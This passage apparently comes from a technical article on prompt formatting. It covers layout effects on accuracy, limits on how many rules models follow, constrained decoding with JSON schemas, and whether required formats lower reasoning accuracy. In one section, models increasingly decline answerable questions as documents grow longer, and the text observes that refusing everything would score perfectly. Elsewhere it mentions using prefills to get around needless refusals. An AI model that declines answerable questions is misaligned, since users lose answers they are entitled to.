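Developers usually choose between whole layouts rather than individual separators. *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?* (He, Rungta and colleagues, 2024) compares the same role, instructions, examples and request written as plain text, Markdown, and the data formats JSON and YAML. The table shows the best and worst layouts for two of the paper's four models, with accuracy or the task's own score.

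| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo, best | Worst | GPT-4 Turbo, best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | JSON 59.7 | Markdown 50.0 | Markdown 81.2 | JSON 73.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | JSON 59.8 | Plain 40.2 | Markdown 86.6 | Plain 82.9 |
| Translating Java to C# | JSON 78.4 | Plain 66.5 | Markdown 77.0 | Plain 68.2 |
| Finding names in financial text | Plain 37.2 | YAML 24.6 | YAML 53.8 | Plain 49.3 |

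On MMLU, the best layout for one model was the worst for the other. An older version of GPT-4 solved 76% of the programming problems with a plain prompt and 22% with JSON. The size of this gap suggests that scoring may have contributed to it. Nearly all the gaps between the best and worst layouts were statistically significant, but He and colleagues chose which two layouts to compare after seeing the scores, which makes a significant result more likely.

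Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, tested newer models: Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open Qwen models. In the first experiment, the models were given 10 to 160 rules for writing a short essay, laid out as Markdown, plain text, prose or a table. In 28 of 30 comparisons between Markdown and plain text, the share of rules followed differed by less than 2.5 percentage points. In the larger of the two exceptions, Gemini followed more rules with Markdown, and in the other, a Qwen model followed more with plain text.

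With 40 rules, the share that Gemini 3.5 Flash followed was 18 percentage points lower when the rules were in prose than when they were in plain text. Many of the affected answers contained no essay, only a fragment of what looked like the model's hidden reasoning. This failure would not have been visible in the average across models.

Layout made a larger difference when the prompt contained a very long document. In a second experiment, Eliav generated an encyclopedia of invented star systems, guilds and creatures and asked the models to recall facts from it. Every layout gave nearly perfect results up to about 64,000 tokens. At the next size, 128,000 tokens, Haiku recalled 38% of the facts from plain text and 82–87% from the other layouts. At 512,000 tokens, Sonnet 5 did best with plain text, recalling 87% of the facts compared with 67% from Markdown.

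Each of these figures comes from 20 questions, asked three times. Sonnet 5's 20-point gap amounts to four questions, too few to be significant in the paired test, whereas Haiku's amounts to nine or ten. Plain text also used the fewest tokens. The same facts took 26% more in Markdown and 37% more in a table, so a layout has to improve the answers enough to justify the extra tokens.

No layout was best across model families in either study, or even across the GPT models. Neither study included XML tags, which Anthropic recommends for Claude. A fair test of tags would need some emails that read like instructions, since tags might not help with ordinary ones.

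### Whether answers copy the prompt's formatting

The layout of a prompt may also affect how the answer looks. Anthropic advises removing Markdown from a prompt to get less of it in the answer, but gives no figures.

Sclar and colleagues provide indirect support. They trained a simple classifier on LLaMA-2-7B's internal state just before the model wrote its first token, to identify which of ten formats the prompt had used. The classifier was right at least 98% of the time on every task. Information about the format is therefore available to the model when it starts to answer, though this doesn't show that the model copies the format.

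Phi-4's output suggests that a model's training can override the prompt's influence on formatting. Mehta's JSON template included the instruction "No markdown", but the model added Markdown code markers anyway, probably because the JSON in its training data often appeared inside code blocks. A developer who removes every asterisk from a prompt may therefore still get bullet points. The effect of a prompt's formatting would be easy to measure by sending the same questions with a Markdown prompt and a plain one, then counting the headings and bullets in the answers. In their experiments, He and Eliav instead scored the answers for correctness or for whether they followed the rules.

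### How many rules a model can follow

Suppose a model follows each rule with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it follows all *n* of them is

P(all *n* rules hold) = pⁿ

If a model follows each of 20 rules 98% of the time, and its failures are independent, it follows all 20 in about two-thirds of its answers (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). To follow all 20 in 90% of answers, it would have to follow each one about 99.5% of the time.

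Harada and colleagues gave ten models writing tasks with up to ten rules and programming tasks with up to six. They kept the tasks the same while adding rules, such as including a keyword or avoiding commas, and used a program to check the results. Every model followed the full set of rules less often as it grew. On the programming tasks, the share of programs that worked stayed fairly stable, so adding style rules mainly led the models to break more of those rules rather than write worse code.

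Eliav's essays extend the range. Every prompt included five rules: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. Any other rules required or banned particular words. The table gives the share of essays that followed every rule, averaged over layouts.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% |
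| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% |

Sonnet 5 followed all ten rules in 93.8% of essays, which corresponds to 99.4% per rule. If it followed each rule independently at that rate, it would follow all 40 in 0.938⁴ ≈ 77% of essays, but it did so in only 24%. The estimate should have been too low, because the added rules about words were easier than the five fixed ones. So the success rate for each rule must fall as the list grows. Rules can also interfere with one another. For example, it is harder to keep an essay within a word limit when it has to include dozens of given words.

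Other departures from independence raise the chance of a perfect answer. If the model fails mainly on a few difficult requests and breaks many rules at once on those, more of its answers will be perfect than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, where 20 rules all fail together 2% of the time, 98% of answers are perfect. An average can also hide one weak rule. If 19 rules always hold and one holds 60% of the time, the average is still 98%, but only 60% of answers follow all 20. The formula is a useful warning, but a developer needs to test the actual list of rules.

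The models could have followed most of the 80 rules and still scored zero, because a model that followed each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 80 right in fewer than 2% of essays. Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) used a less strict measure in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* They asked 20 models to write a business report containing up to 500 given keywords, and the best models achieved 68% accuracy with 500 keywords.

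Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI, reran the keyword test on newer models for its 2026 article *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* and found a roughly tenfold improvement. Including a keyword is one of the easiest rules to follow, so this doesn't contradict Eliav's results from the same year. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva tests combinations of constraints and describes phase transitions, where performance drops abruptly.

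The median context file has 39 instructions, close to the number at which Sonnet 5 followed every rule in only a quarter of essays. But each essay had to satisfy every rule at once, while most instructions in a context file apply to only some tasks. A coding agent can also run a program to check its formatting before it finishes. Developers can let software enforce whatever rules it can, which leaves fewer for the model to follow.

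### Long prompts and the position of instructions

OpenAI and Anthropic give different advice on whether to put instructions before or after long documents. Independent research helps only partly, because much of it concerns facts rather than instructions. Eliav cites a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that six model families retrieved information more accurately from the start or end of a long input than from the middle. It would be reasonable to keep instructions out of the middle too, although a model may treat a command differently from a fact it has to look up.

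Eliav tested placement by putting the same rules in either the system prompt or the user's message. With 160 rules, moving them to the user's message raised compliance (the share of rules followed) by 6.6 percentage points for Haiku and 5.1 for one Qwen model, but lowered it by 8.7 for Gemini and 1.8 for the other Qwen model. Sonnet 5 showed no significant change. For every model except Sonnet 5, placement mattered at least as much as the choice between Markdown and plain text. In both versions, however, the rules came before the essay task and there was no long document, so the test measures the effect of the message role, not whether rules work better at the start or the end of a prompt.

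Length also causes a problem that better positioning may not solve. Eliav asked the models to confirm false statements about the encyclopedia, such as a wrong diameter for a star. The models very rarely agreed, but they declined to answer more often as the text got longer. Haiku's refusal rate rose from 0% with 2,000 tokens to 90% with 128,000, and Sonnet 5's rose from 15% to 79% with 512,000. In 5,760 attempts, the models never invented a fact that was missing from the text. This is less reassuring at the longest lengths, because a model that declined every question would also score perfectly.

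### One template for every model

Benchmarks usually give every model the same prompt, which may suit some models better than others. Sclar and colleagues compared LLaMA-2-13B with LLaMA-2-70B, and LLaMA-2-7B with Falcon-7B. In both pairs, when one model led by at least 2 points in one format, the other model led by at least 2 points in another format about 14% of the time. Both leads were statistically significant in 76% of these reversals for the first pair and 47% for the second.

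*Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2025) tested the alternative of improving the prompt separately for each model. The researchers, from Stanford University and the software company SAP, used five anonymous models and eight datasets, covering tasks such as customer help, document extraction and school mathematics. GPT-4o suggested revisions to the instructions, and the researchers kept a revision only if it scored better on a separate set of examples.

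They compared the rankings before and after using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that switch, adjusted for ties. A value of 1 means the rankings are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The average was 0.23, so roughly six pairs in ten kept their order. On the mathematics questions, an open model with 8 billion parameters moved into first place, ahead of three commercial models and an open one about 15 times its size.

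Some of this reshuffling may be noise. Sadjoli and colleagues did not repeat the optimisation, so they cannot say how much the rankings would vary between runs. On OpenbookQA, where the models already did well and the new prompts barely helped, tau was still −0.11. Small random changes can easily reorder models whose scores are nearly equal. The revised prompts may also have added useful content, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of layout or wording.

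Hua and colleagues found much more stable rankings. When they used a judge, the average correlation between the rankings from different templates was 0.95 on ARC-Challenge, where 1 means identical rankings. But they gave each new template to all the models, whereas Sadjoli and colleagues gave each model its own prompt. The models Hua and colleagues tested also ranged from about 83% to 96% accuracy, so some were too far apart for a change of template to reverse their order.

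The better approach depends on what the benchmark is for. A company choosing a model for its product will probably revise the prompt anyway, so it should compare the models after putting similar effort into the prompt for each. A public benchmark that did this would partly measure the skill of whoever revised the prompts. It could instead run several templates on every model and report the range, as Sclar and colleagues recommend. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that researchers should publish the exact template, the number of variants and how they combined the results. Combining results can also reduce the variation. When Seleznyov and colleagues took the majority answer across several formats, GPT-4.1's average spread fell from 3.2 points to 1.8, though this required running the model once for each format.

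## How a strict output schema is enforced, and why schemas spread

A program that expects the single word "billing" may not be able to use the reply "Sure, I'd file this one under billing!", though a person would understand it. Phi-4's Markdown code markers caused this problem for Mehta's scoring program. The online shop's software could fail in the same way, or because of a missing comma, a misnamed field, or the word "yes" where the database needs true or false.

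Developers first tried to prevent these errors with instructions. Constrained decoding controls the form of an answer far more reliably than instructions do, but it can change which answer the model gives.

### From "reply only in JSON" to enforced schemas

The oldest method is to ask for JSON in the system prompt. Mazur (2023), in *Experimenting with GPT-4 Turbo's JSON mode*, quotes OpenAI's documentation from that year, which says this works well but occasionally produces output that a program can't read as JSON. Developers dealt with this by resending the request or using open-source tools.

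In June 2023, OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced models further trained to write requests to other software. The developer describes a function in JSON Schema, a standard language for stating what JSON data must contain. If a user asks about the weather in Boston, the model returns JSON with the arguments for a weather function. Developers soon also used schemas to specify what an answer should contain. A day after the release, Willison (2023), in *Example of OpenAI function calling API to extract data*, described a program by Kyle McDonald that defined a function for facts from police news articles. The program collected the arguments and never called the function.

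Training made matching JSON likely but didn't guarantee it. JSON mode, which OpenAI released in November 2023, guaranteed valid JSON in nearly all cases, but not any particular fields. The shop's model could have returned {"type": "refund"}, which is valid JSON but useless to the shop. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) found that, in every model it tested, enforcing general JSON syntax produced more answers that matched the schema than no enforcement did, and enforcing the specific schema produced even more.

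Developers using Claude could also write the start of the answer, a technique called prefilling. Starting with an opening brace made an introduction like "Here is the JSON" very unlikely, but it didn't control the rest of the answer.

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) announced in August that the API could guarantee output matching a developer's schema. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI responds to 'very popular demand'* (2024) called it the feature that developers had requested most. On OpenAI's own test of complex schemas, GPT-4 from June 2023 scored below 40%. Training alone brought a new version of GPT-4o to 93%, and blocking invalid tokens brought it to 100%. The last 7 points matter to an agent that makes many structured calls, because if failures are independent, 20 calls at 93% would all match their schemas only 23% of the time.

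The technique was older. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) had described it as compatible with any language model, provided the user can see the probability of every possible next token. OpenAI's service didn't provide those probabilities, so its customers had to wait for the company to build the feature. OpenAI credits several open-source libraries, including Outlines and Guidance, as inspiration.

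Anthropic followed more than a year later, when *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) announced a public beta for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 on 14 November 2025. The feature became generally available on 4 February 2026. Claude models have rejected prefilled answers since the 4.6 generation, and Anthropic explains that they now follow instructions well enough to make most prefills unnecessary. Developers had also used prefills to skip introductions, get around needless refusals and resume interrupted answers. Anthropic now recommends direct instructions for the first use, clear prompting for the second, and a new user message that quotes the end of the interrupted text for the third.

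### A schema for the shop's emails

Suppose the shop wants to know the category of each email and whether the customer is asking for money back. Its schema could look like this:

```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "category": {"type": "string",
     "enum": ["billing", "delivery", "returns", "other"]},
   "refund_requested": {"type": "boolean"}},
 "required": ["category", "refund_requested"],
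 "additionalProperties": false}
```

The answer has to be a JSON object, which is a set of named fields inside braces. "Enum" lists the only values allowed for the category, and "boolean" means true or false. The last two lines require both fields and forbid any others. For the customer who wants the express fee back, a good answer would be {"category": "billing", "refund_requested": true}.

### How software blocks invalid tokens

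Before the model writes anything, software compiles the schema into a grammar, which is a set of rules that defines every text the schema allows. Leaving out optional spaces and line breaks, the shop's grammar is roughly this, with a vertical bar between alternatives:

```
answer   → {"category": category, "refund_requested": boolean}
category → "billing" | "delivery" | "returns" | "other"
boolean  → true | false
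```

Larger schemas work in the same way. *Grammar-Constrained (CFL) Reachability* (2026) describes a conversion in which an object's fields become a chain of rules, a variable-length list becomes a rule that refers to itself, and a choice between types becomes a set of alternatives.

OpenAI uses a context-free grammar, whose rules can refer to themselves and so describe brackets nested to any depth. Outlines uses a finite-state machine, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Such a machine has a fixed number of states, so it can't track an unlimited number of open brackets. This limit doesn't affect the shop's schema, but it would rule out a schema for comment threads in which every reply can contain more replies.

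Compiling takes time, so the first request with a new schema is slower. In 2024, OpenAI put the delay at under 10 seconds for typical schemas and up to a minute for complex ones. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* gives a limit of 180 seconds, after which compilation fails. Anthropic keeps each compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use.

The model then computes a probability for every token, as it would without a schema. Suppose it has written the answer up to the opening quotation mark of the category, and the second column below shows its next-token probabilities. The software uses the grammar to find the valid tokens and sets the probability of all the others to zero. It then renormalises the remaining probabilities by dividing them by their sum (here 65%), so that they add up to 100% again.

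| Next token | Model's probability | Valid | After renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| billing | 45% | yes | 69% |
| refund | 35% | no | 0% |
| delivery | 15% | yes | 23% |
| returns | 3% | yes | 5% |
| other | 2% | yes | 3% |

The software samples one token from the last column, adds it to the answer and repeats the procedure. The set of valid tokens changes every time. For example, an opening brace is valid at the start of the shop's answer but not in the middle of a field name.

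Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, a study of how much accuracy models lose when they have to use a format, write this rule as a formula. With the normalising sum written out, it is

p_masked(xₜ | x₍<t₎) = p(xₜ | x₍<t₎) · valid(xₜ) / Σᵥ p(v | x₍<t₎) · valid(v)

where p is the model's own probability, xₜ is the next token, x₍<t₎ is everything before it, and valid is 1 for tokens that the grammar allows and 0 for the rest. The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary.

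### Why this method is short-sighted

A token is valid if at least one valid answer can still follow it, even if the model gives that answer a very low probability. Suppose the tokenizer splits "refund" into "re" and "fund". The grammar allows "re", because "returns" also begins with it, but then blocks "fund", so the model can only finish the word with "turns". The shop would file the email under returns, even though the model had given that category a very low probability.

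A simpler example shows the size of the effect. A model has an 80% probability of starting its answer with A and a 20% probability of starting with B, and the schema allows both. If nothing blocked the later tokens, the model would reach a valid ending 10% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. Blocking tokens one at a time keeps A at 80%, because A is a valid first token.

The alternative is to ask how often each opening would occur among the whole answers that turn out to be valid:

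A: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08  
B: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

P(A | valid answer) = 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%  
P(B | valid answer) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%

So token-by-token blocking produces A more than twice as often as the model's own probabilities for the valid answers would. After A, it also changes what the model would have written in nine answers out of ten.

*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) has a more extreme example, in which the valid answers are 00000 and any five-digit string of zeros and ones that begins with 1. The model in the example gives these 17 answers equal probability, so 00000 should come up once in 17 times. With token-by-token blocking it comes up half the time, because the model starts with 0 half the time and blocking then forces the remaining digits to be 0.

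The distortion shrinks when the model is already likely to write valid answers. If A and B both led to a valid ending 99% of the time, the two methods would agree exactly, because A and B would keep the same proportions. Describing the format in the prompt therefore helps even when software enforces it. Lee and colleagues left out of their experiment the condition that used a grammar without mentioning the format in the prompt, because it produced incoherent output.

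When a request includes a schema, Anthropic automatically adds a system prompt that explains the expected format, and charges for its tokens. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* warns that in JSON mode, a model that hasn't been asked for JSON may write spaces and line breaks until it reaches the token limit. This is probably because JSON allows blank space between its elements. If the model would otherwise write ordinary prose, the grammar blocks nearly all of its likely output, and blank space may be the most probable option left. OpenAI now rejects JSON mode requests that don't contain the word "JSON".

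OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.5 advises developers to move schemas from the prompt text to Structured Outputs. The model probably still sees them, since OpenAI trained GPT-4o to understand complicated schemas, which would have been pointless if the model never saw them. If so, the schema is still part of the prompt in the broad sense, but the developer no longer has to paste it into the instructions.

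### Correcting the distortion, and what it costs

Grammar-aligned decoding is the name for methods that aim at the second distribution, in which A has 31%. For a whole answer x, the target is

p_aligned(x) = p(x) · valid(x) / Σᵧ p(y) · valid(y)

where the sum runs over all possible answers y. The simplest way to sample from it is to let the model write freely, discard invalid answers and try again. This is exact, but slow when valid answers are rare. In the A and B example, 26% of answers are valid, so it takes about four attempts on average. If one answer in a thousand were valid, it would take a thousand.

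Weighting each token correctly the first time would be faster. This means multiplying the token's probability by the chance that a valid answer follows, which a 2024 paper by Park and colleagues calls "expected future grammaticality". In the example, this chance is 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, whereas ordinary blocking treats both as 1. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) points out that computing it exactly is intractable, because the software would have to add up every possible continuation.

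Park and colleagues therefore estimate it from earlier samples. Their method, ASAp, starts by assuming that every allowed opening leads to a valid answer. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains that ASAp then subtracts the probability of each invalid beginning found in its samples, so the estimates improve with every attempt. It works well when a few common errors account for most of the invalid answers. But according to *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024), ASAp has to discover each error separately, and the number of possible errors can grow exponentially with the length of the answer. In that case, ASAp is hardly faster than discarding invalid answers and retrying.

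Other methods make different compromises. *AdapTrack* (2025) backtracks when the grammar has blocked tokens that held much of the model's probability, so the model can choose another opening. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods start from one valid answer and repeatedly propose changes to it, while sequential Monte Carlo methods develop several partial answers at once and drop the less promising ones. All of these methods require extra computation for each answer. With a schema as small as the shop's and a model already likely to follow it, there would be very little distortion to correct.

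### What the guarantee covers

If the software supports the schema and the answer is complete, the answer will have the required fields, the right types and, apart from an exception at Anthropic, only values the schema allows. The answer can still be false. For example, {"category": "returns", "refund_requested": false} matches the shop's schema but is wrong for a customer who has asked for a fee back. An error like this can be harder to notice than broken JSON, which makes the program stop.

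*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) reports such a gap between valid form and correct meaning, and finds that it depends on model size. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) likewise holds that enforcement secures syntax but not correct values, so it scores the accuracy of the values as well as compliance with the schema.

A schema can lead to false answers. OpenAI warns that the model will always try to follow the schema and may invent values when the input is unrelated to the schema. Suppose the shop adds a required order number, and a customer doesn't give one. The model must fill the field with text, and a made-up number would satisfy the schema. OpenAI's system requires every field, but the developer can allow null, which means "nothing here", and tell the model when to use it.

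The form itself can also fail in several ways:

- **Refusals.** If the model declines a request for safety reasons, the refusal doesn't have to match the schema. OpenAI returns it in a separate field, and Anthropic marks it with a special stop reason.
- **Cut-off answers.** An answer that reaches the token limit may end before its closing brace. Every token was valid, but the whole isn't.
- **Loops.** Ted Sanders of OpenAI, whom Willison quotes, says that failures under Structured Outputs are "rarer but more catastrophic", because a confused model can get stuck printing technically valid text. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* finds that smaller models repeat themselves endlessly more often.
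- **Capitals.** Anthropic doesn't guarantee the capitalisation of values in an enum. If a schema allows "Conversation topic 3", Claude may return "Conversation Topic 3" without any error, so Anthropic recommends ignoring case when comparing values.

### How much of JSON Schema the software supports

JSON Schema has many features, and no engine (the software that does the blocking) supports all of them. The largest comparison is *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), which collected 9,558 schemas from real sources, including public code, function definitions and system configurations. It tested four open-source engines with a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and the built-in schema enforcement of OpenAI and Google's Gemini with the companies' own models.

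They counted how many schemas each engine accepted without an error and how many produced a valid answer in a single attempt. The compliance rate is the second number divided by the first, and it measures how reliable an engine is once it has accepted a schema. The table gives the results for 1,707 function definitions and for a set of 1,240 large schemas from GitHub, as percentages of all the schemas in each set.

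| Engine | Functions: accepted | Functions: valid answer | Large schemas: accepted | Large schemas: valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama alone) | 100 | 90 | 100 | 13 |
| Guidance | 98 | 96 | 60 | 41 |
| llama.cpp | 98 | 95 | 61 | 39 |
| XGrammar | 100 | 93 | 69 | 28 |
| Outlines | 99 | 95 | 47 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 89 | 89 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini | 86 | 86 | under 1 | – |

Blocking invalid tokens helped only a little with function definitions, where the small model already got nine in ten right without it. With large schemas, the best engine tripled the share of valid answers but still failed on more than half. The Outlines engine did badly mainly because it ran out of time. Geng and colleagues allowed 40 seconds for compiling the schema and another 40 for generating the answer.

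OpenAI accepted very few of the large schemas, but nearly all its answers for those it accepted were valid. It apparently rejects schemas that it can't enforce. Anthropic's current service also does this, returning an error for schemas that refer to themselves or that set a minimum for a number or a maximum length for a text. OpenAI's current guide allows limits on numbers, so a schema written for one company may not work with the other.

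XGrammar takes the opposite, permissive approach. On an official test suite with 45 categories of JSON Schema features, it had compilation errors in only three categories but let some invalid JSON through in 38. Guidance had compilation errors in 25 categories and let invalid JSON through in one. A newer version of XGrammar still accepts some invalid JSON. *DConstrain* (2026) gives the example of a schema that requires a value to match exactly one of two types, integer or number. Zero matches both, so it should be rejected, but the newer version accepts it. A developer who uses a permissive engine should therefore check the finished answer against the original schema.

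Guidance performed best overall, but the benchmark's code is on the Guidance project's own page, so the result should be treated with some caution. The figures are also from January 2025, and the engines have changed since. They are better evidence of how differently engines can handle the same schema than of which engine is best now.

The same study found that blocking can speed a model up or slow it down, depending on the software. When the schema allows only one continuation, such as the name of the next field after the shop's category, Guidance inserts it without running the model. In tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Guidance took 6 to 10 milliseconds per token, compared with 15 to 17 for the model alone. Outlines took at least 30, plus several seconds to compile each schema.

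### Why schemas became common

Schemas suit the way programmers already work. A program that handles the shop's emails needs a definition of what an email record contains, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's software libraries can convert that definition into a schema. Agents increased demand for schemas because every tool call is a structured message that another program has to read.

Companies have also removed some of the alternatives to strict schemas. Claude Opus 5.5 rejects prefilled answers, and developers can no longer force it to call a tool. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* tells developers who need JSON that matches a schema to use structured outputs or strict tools, which enforce a schema on the model's tool calls.

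Schemas also make some emphatic wording unnecessary. Leaked system prompts contain hundreds of emphatic lines about formatting, and OpenAI lists "no need for strongly worded prompts" among the benefits of Structured Outputs. With a schema, the shop could delete "NEVER reply with anything except the category", because a completed answer could not break that rule. The model would still need instructions on which category to choose.

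Anthropic says each optional field in a schema roughly doubles part of the compiled grammar, and it allows at most 24 of them in a request. It also suggests trying a plain request first, because newer models can reliably match complex schemas when told to, especially if the developer's program retries after a failure. Even without a schema, a recent model would probably return one of the shop's four categories almost every time, so the schema would mainly save the shop from writing code to handle the exceptions.

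## Experiments on whether required formats harm reasoning and writing

A schema can guarantee that an answer has the right fields, but the model still has to solve the problem while filling them in. The format tax is the accuracy or quality of free-form answers minus that of answers in a required format. Published estimates of the effect of requiring a format run from a loss of more than 60 percentage points to a gain of more than 10. Much of this range comes from differences in the required format, which was two short fields in some experiments and a long form in others, and from whether the model could work out the answer before filling it in.

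### The dispute of 2024

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, tested five of the smaller models of the time, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. On the three reasoning tasks (school mathematics, joining the last letters of several words, and tracking objects as people swap them), the models usually did worse when they had to answer in JSON, XML or YAML. The researchers averaged results over nine slightly differently worded prompts and had another model pick out the final answers, so that an unusual layout wouldn't count as a reasoning error.

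The loss depended on how much of the format the prompt specified. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 76% right in plain text, 75% when told only to answer in JSON, and 49% when the prompt also specified the fields. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 87% to 23% when the prompt specified the fields, but 60% of its JSON answers had parsing errors, so much of that fall may be unrelated to reasoning. GPT-3.5 Turbo made almost no parsing errors, so they don't explain its fall. Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at about 89% in all three conditions.

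GPT-3.5 was at a clear disadvantage on the last-letter task in JSON mode because it always put the answer field before the reasoning field, so it answered before doing any working. On classification tasks, JSON mode did about as well as plain text and sometimes better, for example when Gemini had to choose among 49 diseases. Tam and colleagues suggest that limiting the possible answers prevents some errors. The online shop's email sorting is also a classification task.

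In November 2024, Will Kurt of .txt, a company that builds tools for enforcing output formats, replied in *Say What You Mean* that the prompts were not comparable. The free-form prompt for the last-letter task described the expected answer, while the JSON-mode prompt included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields. Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. The model scored 78% with enforced structure and 77% without it on mathematics, 77% and 73% on last letters, and 44% and 41% on tracking objects.

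Kurt's objection is sound, but his figures are weak evidence that structure helps. The last-letter gap is six questions out of 150. The 73% score comes from the same JSON prompt without enforcement, so the comparison leaves out any accuracy lost by asking for JSON. His free-form prompt scored 66%, but the JSON prompt also added a role and fuller instructions, so that gap has several possible causes.

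He also rescored one set of free-form answers from the original study. Accuracy was 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with the model that Tam and colleagues had used to extract answers, and 61% with a looser pattern. Changing only the scoring method moved accuracy by up to 26 points, about as much as GPT-3.5 lost on mathematics.

### The request costs more than the enforcement

Lee and colleagues separated the two possible causes in April 2026. They tested ten models with four formats: JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, a markup language for scientific documents. Three of the four tasks tested reasoning, using 500 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 logic puzzles. The fourth was open-ended writing. The required structure had only two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer.

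They counted correct answers even when the format was invalid. On the mathematics problems, their first scoring program missed many correct answers inside markup, so they switched to using a model as the judge. The average measured loss on that set fell from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the original loss was due to scoring errors.

The table shows the average change in accuracy across the three reasoning tasks, in percentage points. The first six models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, enforcement was available only for JSON.

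| Model | Free-form accuracy | Format requested | Requested and enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 |
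| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 |

For the open-weight models, Lee and colleagues compared every combination of model, task and format, with and without enforcement, with the same model's free-form answers. Of these 144 comparisons, 72 showed a statistically significant loss and 4 a significant gain. Chance alone would produce about seven significant results, split between losses and gains. The comparisons aren't independent, because the researchers collected one answer per question and used each set of free-form answers as the baseline for eight comparisons. But chance could explain so many more losses than gains only if it had raised the baseline scores of most of the models.

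Mathematics accounted for 40 of the losses and logic puzzles for 26. The science questions produced few significant effects, though losses are also harder to detect with only 198 questions. At least some of the gains reflect unusually poor free-form answers. For instance, SmolLM3's free-form answers to the science questions scored 23%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

To find out where the loss came from, the researchers kept the prompt the same and switched enforcement on and off. Of 72 combinations, 39 showed a significant effect. In 36 of these, requesting the format in the prompt was enough to produce the effect, and in the other three it appeared only with enforcement. Averaged over all settings, accuracy was 61.5% in free form, 57.3% with a requested format and 55.7% with an enforced one. The request therefore accounts for about 4 points of a loss of nearly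 6, so grammar-aligned decoding, which corrects the distortion from blocked tokens, could recover only a small part of the loss.

Enforcement can still sharply reduce a particular model's accuracy. GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on mathematics fell by 59 points when the software enforced XML, but by less than 3 when the prompt only requested it. Under enforcement, the model filled the answer field with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of a solution. Enforced JSON caused no similar drop, and the older GPT-5 nano scored 87% with the same XML prompt. Lee and colleagues think the newer model's training for structured output was designed around JSON. Training may also matter more generally, as Schall and de Melo tested 11 models in *The Hidden Cost of Structure* and found that enforced structure often helped base models but frequently hurt instruction-tuned ones on generation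 tasks.

Asking for a format probably lowers accuracy by changing how much reasoning the model writes out. About 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the free-form answer to the same question, and the median change was 162 fewer tokens. Correct answers most often became wrong when their length changed most, in either direction. This is only a correlation, and at the temperature used, some answers would have changed between two runs of the same prompt.

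### Long schemas and hard problems

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) used a much longer schema, with a prompt of 1,774 characters. The model had to restate the problem, classify it, estimate its difficulty, list every known value with its unit and role, name likely pitfalls, check each step and describe an alternative method, as well as give the answer. A model could therefore solve the problem correctly and still have much left to write.

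To separate the format from these extra demands, Fan wrote a control prompt that asked for nearly the same content in ordinary prose. It is 1,280 characters long, 28% shorter than the JSON prompt. The models answered 100 problems from the hardest level of a competition mathematics set. The table gives average accuracy over three runs.

| Model | Short free-form prompt | Detailed prose | Long JSON schema |
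|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | – | 44.0% |

The control divides each loss in two:

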